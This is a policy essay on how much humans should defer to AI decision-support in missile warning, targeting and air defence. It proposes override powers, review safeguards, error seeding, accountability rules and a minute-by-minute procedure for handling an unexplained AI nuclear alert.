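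Parry and Viehoff also object that an authority's directions do not bind people who could do even better by another method within their abilities. Suppose a fresh drone image is available for one vehicle in five and always shows what the vehicle is. A reviewer who accepts the software's "military" verdicts except where an image contradicts them reduces the wrong strikes from 50 to about 40 and loses no military targets. The reviewer doesn't need to sense which verdicts are wrong, because the images identify some of them.

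Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, proposes a similar rule for reliable AI systems in general. People should defer by default, but withhold deference in four situations:

- The question lies outside the field in which the system has proved itself.
- There is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors.
- A comparably reliable person or system disagrees.
- The user has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider.

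Users can apply most of these conditions even when the output is opaque, because none requires guessing which answer is wrong. The last is the hardest to apply, because an analyst may not know whether the software has already used a given report. Lange also thinks few current systems have earned deference, which would require sustained accuracy in their field and a way for users to tell when these exceptions apply.

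How accurate military systems will become is a separate dispute. The lawyer Kevin Jon Heller argues in *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2025) that combat using machines will eventually be more humane than combat with human soldiers. Bo, one of his critics, replies that claims about the accuracy of such weapons are dubious today, and Schwarz and Renic expect poor data to make them brittle. Heller concedes these points. Rapid progress in AI makes his prediction easier to believe for tasks such as recognising vehicles or aircraft, where armed forces can measure the results. For warnings of nuclear attack, nobody can show that a system is accurate enough for operators to start deferring to it.

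### An AI that argues the alarm is false

Sankaran (2019), in *A Different Use for Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Weapons Command and Control*, suggests using AI to strengthen the case for restraint. An algorithm trained on past false alarms would look for evidence that an alarm is false and present it to the people deciding, rather than only helping to detect attacks. Sankaran is responding to the physicist Richard Garwin's complaint that warning systems leave the decision-maker "simply to endorse the claim of the sensors".

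Sankaran wants restraint to depend less on instinct than it did for Petrov, or for Leonard Perroots, an American general who chose not to raise readiness when Soviet forces went on unusual alert during a NATO exercise in 1983. A presidential advisory board later called that decision "fortuitous, if ill-informed". The Perroots case also shows a limit of Sankaran's idea, because a search for faulty sensors would not have shown that restraint was right. The Soviet alert was real, but the Soviet Union was not about to attack.

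The training data are a bigger problem. An algorithm trained only on past warnings, all of them false, could score perfectly by dismissing every alarm. Simulated attacks would help if they were realistic. It would probably be better for the software to test specific explanations for an alarm that officers could check themselves, such as sunlight on a satellite, a falling rocket body or a scheduled test.

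Such software would also affect decisions when it found no fault. In the earlier example, two independent sensors make an attack 91 per cent likely. Suppose the software finds a plausible fault in 90 per cent of false alarms but also in 10 per cent of real attacks. The probability of an attack then falls to about 52 per cent if it finds a fault and rises to about 99 per cent if it doesn't. A tool built to encourage restraint could therefore strengthen the case for launching, and nobody can measure whether its failure to find a fault deserves that much weight. An enemy could also plant signs of a fault to hide a real attack.

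The proposal is still worth pursuing because an officer with eight minutes could not check for every known kind of malfunction by hand. The software should report which explanations it has tested, without giving an overall verdict.

### Different powers for different roles

Armed forces can choose among four rules, and each suits a different situation.

| Rule | Works best when | Fails when |
|---|---|---|
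| Equal freedom to use force or refrain | The person has separate evidence and both mistakes are irreversible | The person sees only what the system sees |
| Veto only | Delay is cheap | Holding fire can kill the defenders |
| Power to mark doubt but not to suppress a report | Someone higher up has more evidence | Nobody has time to consider the mark |
| Deference above a proven accuracy | Tests cover the present conditions | The event is too rare to test |

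Gaube and colleagues divide authority similarly in their example of AI for air traffic control. Controllers make immediate decisions for their own sectors, while supervisors decide whether to switch a system off.

A sensor operator in missile warning should be able to mark an alert as doubtful and give the reason, but not to delete it. If the operator wrongly deletes an alert, nobody else can correct the mistake, even though commanders have sources the operator lacks. Somebody still has to close false alarms, or the president would hear about several a week. The power to close them belongs at the first level that can compare independent sensors, which in the American system is NORAD. This rule is safe only if a doubtful report does not by itself trigger a response that is hard to reverse.

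A target reviewer should be able to veto a strike immediately but not to order one that the software has advised against. If the reviewer thinks the software has wrongly left out a target, they should propose it with separate evidence for someone else to approve. Waiting for approval may sometimes let a fleeting target escape. An exception for troops under fire would cover the cases where the delay would do the most harm.

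An air-defence crew needs to be able to override the system both to fire and to hold fire. Against ballistic missiles, deferring to a well-tested system may be the only workable rule, as long as the airspace is free of friendly and civilian aircraft. Where such aircraft are present, the crew should have to confirm a track before firing if time allows, because the system may misclassify an aircraft, as Patriot did in 2003. The crew should also be free to fire in self-defence at a threat they can see but the system has missed.

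A head of state should be free to reject any warning, however many sensors support it, but the power to order a launch when the warning system reports no attack should be much more limited. Such a launch would be a first strike, and the time pressure that justifies leaving the decision to one person would not apply. An enemy might have hidden its missiles, but the arrival of the warheads would reveal the attack, and a launch order could still follow.

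In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, the former US official Chris McGuire supports wide use of AI in early warning but insists that a human make the first decision to use nuclear weapons, because that decision would break a barrier that has held since 1945. He expects people to delegate many later decisions, perhaps some of them to AI.

The president can use the freedom to refuse only if people lower down pass on their doubts with the warning. Shanahan, a retired general, argues that leaders must know what part AI played in the intelligence and recommendations they receive, and warns that a real crisis may leave no time to ask.

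## How should override and escalation checks be built?

Officers can pass a doubt up to the president only if the warning procedure gives them a way to express it. The American procedure leaves little room for this, judging by the timetable for a Russian attack in *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (Blair, 2019).

Satellites detect a launch within about a minute and send the data to several command centres at once. By the fourth minute, the warning teams at NORAD and Strategic Command must rate their confidence that missiles threaten North America as "no", "medium" or "high". After a medium or high rating, staff have about five minutes to reach the president and advisers. Around the ninth minute, the head of Strategic Command spends a minute describing the threat and the possible responses, and recommends one. Ground radars detect the missiles between the 10th and 15th minutes. The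 president has until about the 17th to decide.

Blair, a former missile launch officer, wrote from outside the government, and the details may have changed. But if the timetable is roughly right, an officer who thinks an alert is probably false but cannot rule it out has no suitable answer, because "no" ends the matter and "medium" brings in the president. The president may also hear a recommendation for a nuclear strike before any radar could have confirmed the attack.

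*Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment* (Chambers, Warden and colleagues, 2019) describes a stricter sequence. Analysts first judge the warning in light of the international situation, two kinds of sensor must then confirm it, and a conference weighs all the evidence before the president considers a response. Both accounts could be right if the early call to the president is only preparation, though a president who has just heard a recommendation to launch may not see the call as preparation.

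Official descriptions also make the decision sound less hurried than Blair's timetable does. According to a Department of Defense handbook, the president hears about the diplomatic and legal implications of a strike and may consult allies. Blair's timetable leaves about eight minutes for all of this. Blair adds that the chairman of the Joint Chiefs and other senior advisers sometimes fail to join the call in time, and that they speak only if the president asks for their views.

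### Checks on a missile warning

An AI alert that nobody can explain should be enough for a crew to look harder, for command centres to open a telephone line, and for commanders to take steps they can easily reverse. It should not by itself raise official confidence that an attack is under way from "no" to "medium". This rule rests on arithmetic and history, since nobody seems to have tested it experimentally. On the illustrative figures used earlier, the chance of attack after a single alarm is only 1 per cent, which is enough to justify starting a bomber's engines but far too low to support confidence.

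The rule would do harm if a model detected a real attack that people could not see in the sensor data. The harm should be small, because staff could still find the president and protect the bombers while they wait for the radars. Alert fatigue is a more likely problem. In a 2006 review, Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues found that clinicians overrode between 49 and 96 per cent of the drug-safety alerts that hospital software gave them. Staff would soon give little attention to a model that alerted them several times a shift, so its users would have to limit how often it issues alerts.

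The crew also need a way to see the satellite and radar readings without going through the model, as the officers who rejected the false alarms of 1979 and 1980 did. One crew could work with the model while a second records what the sensors show without seeing the model's output, and the two could then compare notes. This takes more people, and the second crew must maintain a skill that they rarely need and can easily lose. According to Chambers and colleagues, staff across the American government followed the routine behaviour of Soviet nuclear forces every day during the Cold War, but this practice has since declined.

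One named person should then state how confident they are, because in a large conference everyone can assume that someone else has checked. Under the 2011 procedures that Hayes analysed, NORAD's commander assesses attacks on North America. The commander should state separately whether the equipment is working, what each kind of sensor has detected and how likely an attack is. NORAD's old phrase "system confidence" made it easy to confuse whether the equipment was working with how likely an attack was. The commander also needs the option of answering "possible but unconfirmed".

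The 2011 procedures show another way listeners can misread a number. For missiles fired at forces abroad, the Missile Warning Center gives users a "worst case" account of the event and points out any information it knows to be false. A worst case helps soldiers decide whether to take cover, but a president who hears "40 missiles" needs to know whether that is the worst case or the best estimate.

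The named person must be able to end an alarm as well as raise one. According to Odom, NORAD opened a conference about the Soviet test launches of March 1980, and officers closed it five minutes later because they had worked out that the missiles would land in Kamchatka.

Crews also need a default for when time runs out. If nobody has reached a judgment by the fourth minute, the alert should go up the chain marked "unconfirmed", since silence could be mistaken for reassurance or agreement. If the president has not decided by the deadline, nothing should be launched. Chambers and colleagues partly support this approach, arguing that nuclear use is a possible outcome of the process, not the presumed one, and that the conference should not be structured to press the president to decide. But they would keep the option of a prompt launch, and they regard a massive launch on a wholly false warning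 as extremely unlikely. They worry more about a hasty misjudgment in the middle of a real war. The default is compatible with their view because the president could still order a launch before the deadline.

Finally, crews need a quick way to take back a mistake. Under the 2011 rules for warning forces abroad, a crew that has sent a false report must immediately send a cancellation and tell everyone on the conference call. If the equipment keeps producing errors, the crew may switch off its outgoing reports until the fault is fixed. Crews should have the same power over an AI model in the warning system for North America. They would be more willing to switch off the model if the separate sensor feed kept running, because they would still have its data.

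### Checks on a targeting recommendation

People reviewing targets should record their own judgment before they see the software's recommendation. Tests in medicine show both benefits and drawbacks. In 2022 Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues asked 19 veterinary radiologists to read X-rays with help from an AI. Those who had to record a provisional answer first were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to ask a colleague for a second opinion. Recording the first answer did not lengthen the task.

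The measure therefore made people more independent without making them better at telling good advice from bad. A targeting unit could make up for this by automatically sending every disagreement between reviewer and software to another person, so that nobody has to decide to ask for a second opinion.

Forced delays have a similar record. Buçinca and colleagues tested one design that made people wait before they saw the AI's suggestion and another that showed it only to people who asked for it. Like the design in which people decided first, these mainly helped people who enjoy hard thinking. In targeting, a delay probably helps most when useful new information, such as a drone image, arrives during it, because otherwise a tired reviewer will just wait for it to end.

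A reviewer cannot always form a judgment before seeing the software's recommendation. If software picks one man out of two million people, the reviewer has no opinion about him until it names him. The reviewer could still read the intercepts and images, and write down what they establish, before seeing the confidence score. If they establish nothing, the reviewer would find that out before a score of 95 per cent could influence the assessment.

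The source evidence should stay on the screen with the recommendation, with the date and origin of each item. A date would have been especially useful at Minab, where the entry for the school was years old. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco list letting users build their own displays and redesign their workflows among the strengths of decision support. This is usually a strength, but a reviewer with a long queue might remove the evidence panel because it slows them down. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco also warn that people may cross-check less because they believe the software "already cross-checks everything". Units should therefore be able to rearrange the evidence panel but not remove it.

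Refusing a target should take no more effort than approving it. If approval takes one click and refusal takes a written justification and a call to a superior, a busy reviewer is more likely to approve. The evidence for this is mostly indirect, from research showing that people tend to stay with whatever option takes least effort. Auditors need to know why someone refused, but asking reviewers for a short reason in both cases, perhaps from a list, keeps the effort equal and also records the reasons for approvals. If nobody reviews a target in time, it should lapse rather than be approved automatically.

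A second reviewer should check targets where the expected harm to civilians is high. In the earlier example, the careful reviewer lets through 50 of 100 wrong recommendations and rejects 45 of 900 right ones. If a second reviewer of the same ability judges independently, and either can refuse, only 25 wrong ones get through, but about 88 right ones are rejected. The second reviewer should not see the first one's approval, because the gain disappears if they go along with it.

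Second reviews take staff time, but units do not need them for every target. In a Swedish trial of breast screening with about 80,000 women, software decided whether each mammogram needed one reader or two. Radiologists' reading work fell by 44 per cent, and they found at least as many cancers. The comparison with targeting is imperfect, because the software that recommends a target may also estimate the civilian harm from the same data. In Minab, planners believed that the school was a military building, so an estimate based on their records would probably have been too low to trigger a second review. Units should therefore also send a random sample of the targets rated low-risk to a second reviewer.

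### How much one reviewer can check

Reviewers need a limit on how many recommendations they receive. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), four groups of psychologists and computer scientists checked an AI's grading of student tests. They had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer, and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to learn where the AI was weak and to concentrate on borderline cases. The study was small and recorded participants' opinions of the work, not how many errors they caught.

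Reviewing mainly borderline cases makes sense for grades but is dangerous for strikes, because reviewers would miss the errors the software makes with confidence. Rosen and Anderson-Samways want a human to review each AI-generated target carefully at every stage of the targeting process. A unit can do that only if the software holds back each reviewer's next target until they have finished the last one. Some targets will escape during the wait. In an emergency, a commander could let reviewers take targets faster, but should have to do so under their own name and for a fixed period. Otherwise the faster pace will probably become normal. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco expect decision support to bring pressure for fewer staff and shorter reviews.

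The unit should also pause its use of a type of recommendation when reviewers refuse unusually many of them. Suppose reviewers see 200 recommendations a day and normally refuse 5 per cent, or ten. If their refusals are independent, chance alone would produce 20 or more in a day about once a year. A day with 20 refusals is therefore a good reason to pause and find out whether the software has changed, the enemy has started using decoys or the reviewers have had new instructions. The pause should cover only the affected kind of target, such as vehicles under trees, and staff should still be able to develop those targets by hand.

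A refusal limit does not count bad recommendations that reviewers approve, so a unit whose staff approve everything will never reach it, however bad the software gets. A reviewer may withhold a justified refusal to avoid being the one who halts operations. The unit therefore needs a second trigger based on confirmed errors, and should also treat an unusually low refusal rate as a warning.

These measures do not suit every task. Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, gives the example of catapult launches from aircraft carriers, during which the US Navy tells F/A-18 pilots to keep their hands off the controls. The flight computer sets the best angle for climbing away, and a pilot who corrects it makes a crash more likely. Some air defence against ballistic missiles is similar. There, the useful checks come earlier, when a commander decides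 where and when to switch on automatic fire.

Override and escalation checks also depend on what an armed force specifies when it buys a system. In *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, Lugo and Davis (2026) took an invented AI program through the planning steps of the Pentagon's main process for buying software. They found that the controls for human oversight sit in supplementary documents, not in the plans that program offices have to write, so each office interprets them for itself. A buyer can easily write into a contract that refusing a recommendation must be as easy as accepting it, and that the interface must include a fixed evidence panel. Both are also simple to test before delivery, but much harder to obtain afterwards.

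### Who takes the blame

Even a well-designed refusal button is of little use to operators who expect to suffer for pressing it. Following the software looks safer because they can blame it if the recommendation was bad, but the organisation may prefer to blame them. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, the operator absorbs the blame and protects the system and its makers. Her examples include the Air France crash of 2009, after which much of the attention went to the pilots' mistakes, although the autopilot had suddenly disconnected and left them in a confusing situation.

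Gaube and colleagues describe the same danger when oversight makes people responsible for preventing harm but gives them no real means of doing it. Rosen and Anderson-Samways propose making a specific individual accountable for each engagement, which could have this effect if that individual is the reviewer with 20 seconds per target. The accountable person should be whoever sets the pace and the staffing, usually a commander. The reviewer should answer only for how they did the check.

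Written rules can unintentionally encourage one kind of mistake. Hayes notes that under the 2011 warning procedures for forces abroad, a crew that sends a false report has to cancel it, but a crew that fails to report a qualifying missile has committed a "mission failure". Treating the miss as worse is reasonable when troops have a few minutes to take cover. In nuclear warning, the same rules would encourage crews to report anything doubtful, which is safe only if their superiors are free to dismiss those reports.

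A workable rule would protect a refusal, even one that later proved wrong, if the person had the authority to refuse, gave an honest reason and recorded it at the time. The rule would not cover lying, refusing to look at the evidence or disobeying a lawful order after the commander had heard the doubt. Someone outside the reviewer's chain of command should judge disputed cases. The protection should extend to performance reports and postings, because a superior can usually punish a refusal without a court martial.

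Approval quotas undo this protection even if nobody is punished for refusing. If superiors rate staff by the number of targets they approve, as one Israeli source reported, each refusal hurts the reviewer's rating. A quota for refusals would be just as bad, because reviewers would meet it by rejecting good targets. Superiors could instead rate reviewers on how well they separate right recommendations from wrong ones, but they would need a way to measure this.

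Aviation offers a model for learning from mistakes that people would rather hide. In 1975 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses American pilots, set up a scheme for reporting safety problems. It soon concluded that people would not confide in an agency that could punish them, so NASA, which removes names from the reports, took over in 1976. A pilot who unintentionally breaks a rule and reports it within ten days normally escapes a fine or suspension, but the scheme does not protect people from the consequences of crimes or accidents.

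An armed force could copy the separation by sending reports of wrong recommendations, and of wrong refusals, to a body with no say over careers. Secrecy would limit how widely it could share the lessons. Because people choose whether to report, the reports can show what kinds of mistakes happen but not how often.

### Measuring whether refusals are right

To find out how often mistakes happen, a unit needs complete records and some cases where it already knows the answer. The log for each target should record what the reviewer saw, their first judgment, the time they spent, their decision and reason, and the software version. Rosen and Anderson-Samways would also keep any written reasoning the software produced.

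Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight, oversight of the whole system and oversight of compliance with rules. The same log can serve all three. A supervisor can use it to see a queue growing, an engineer to notice that the software has got worse at recognising trucks since the season changed, and an inspector to check whether anyone approved 300 targets in an hour.

The most direct way to measure reviewers is to slip known errors into their work. Airports test baggage screeners this way, using software that inserts pictures of guns or knives into X-rays of real bags and afterwards tells the screener that the object was not real. Inserting errors may also keep reviewers alert, because people miss more targets when targets are rare. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues found that people searching cluttered images for tools missed 7 per cent of them when half the images contained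 one, but 30 per cent when only one image in a hundred did.

A targeting unit should seed correct recommendations that look wrong, as well as wrong ones that look right. If it seeded only errors, a reviewer could score perfectly by refusing everything. The results are more reliable for units than for individuals. A reviewer who catches 10 of 20 seeded errors may have a true catch rate anywhere from about 27 to 73 per cent, so a ranking of staff by these scores would mostly reflect luck. With 100 seeded errors across the whole unit, the margin of error for the unit's catch rate is about 10 percentage points either way.

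A seeded target must never reach a weapon, so the software has to block it from leaving the review stage whatever the reviewer decides. Seeding live missile-warning systems is too dangerous to allow. NORAD's false alarm of November 1979 came from test data that had entered the live warning system, and Blair knew of an exercise in which Strategic Command mistakenly retransmitted a practice launch order as a real one. Warning crews should practise on separate equipment, with simulated attacks as well as false alarms, so that they do not learn to cancel every warning.

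Inventing seeded cases is also easier than predicting the mistakes the software will make, so auditors should follow up a random sample of real decisions. Refused targets are easier to follow up because the building is still standing and a drone can watch who uses it. Approved targets may have been destroyed, and the unit itself is likely to have recorded them as military.

Hayes (2026), in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01*, argues that the methods Strategic Command uses to estimate the reliability of its nuclear procedures and weapons may give its commanders false confidence. A unit's high score on exercises it designed itself may also give its commanders false confidence.

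### One opaque alert, minute by minute

Suppose a model merging satellite, radar and intelligence data reports with 97 per cent confidence that 30 missiles are on their way from Russia, but gives no reasons. If the missiles are real, the first will land in about 30 minutes. The procedure proposed below, which nobody has tested, keeps Blair's timetable but changes what people do in it.

| Minutes after the apparent launch | Who acts | What they do |
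|---|---|---|
| 1 | Warning crew | Acknowledge the alert, which opens a line between the command centres and appears on every screen as "unexplained" |
| 1 to 3 | Raw-data crew | Record what the satellites show, without seeing the model's result |
| 1 to 3 | Duty officer | Checks for scheduled tests and faults, and asks whether other centres see the same numbers |
| 4 | NORAD's commander, or a named deputy | States whether the equipment works, what each kind of sensor has detected and how likely an attack is. With satellite data alone, the highest possible answer is "possible but unconfirmed" |
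| 4 to 9 | Pentagon duty officer | Reaches the president and advisers, and passes on the commander's statement with any recorded doubts |
| 9 to 10 | Head of Strategic Command | Describes the options, including waiting and a delayed order, but recommends none |
| 10 to 15 | Radar crews | Report what they see before they hear the model's prediction |
| 15 at the latest | NORAD's commander | Declares the attack confirmed, cancelled or still unconfirmed |
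| 15 to 17 | President | Hears a recommendation only if the attack is confirmed, and then decides |
| After 17 | All centres | If there is no order, nobody launches, and the crews go on checking |

Between the fourth and ninth minutes, commanders may also take reversible protective steps if Russia is unlikely to mistake them for preparations to attack.

If the raw-data crew find no heat from any launch, and the satellites are working and have a clear view, the commander can cancel the alert at the fourth minute. The cancellation should go to every centre that received the alert, and the line should stay open until the radars have had time to detect anything the satellites missed. If the satellites do show 30 heat sources, the commander still cannot call the attack confirmed. The model led the crew to look sooner, but it added nothing to the official confidence, because they would have reported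 the same thing without it.

The main drawback of waiting for radar confirmation is that the president may have less time to decide in a real attack. If the radars detect the missiles at the tenth minute, the commander can confirm the attack almost at once, and the president loses little time. If they detect them only at the fifteenth, the president has two minutes to hear a recommendation and act on it. The president could use those minutes to place a delayed order instead, which would allow more time to find out whether the attack is real. Under the present timetable, the president would hear a recommendation at about the ninth minute and have longer to consider it, but for most of that time would have evidence from only one kind of sensor.

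The procedure works much less well for a missile launched from a submarine near the coast, which would take 15 minutes from launch to impact. Coastal radars would detect the missile earlier, but staff might reach the president with only a minute or two left. In most such cases the default would apply, and the country would have to rely on forces that can survive the first strike.

The first four minutes are the part most likely to fail in practice. If rehearsals show that the raw-data crew need six minutes, the commander should still speak at minute four and say that the crew's reading is missing. The president would then hear the reading during the call.
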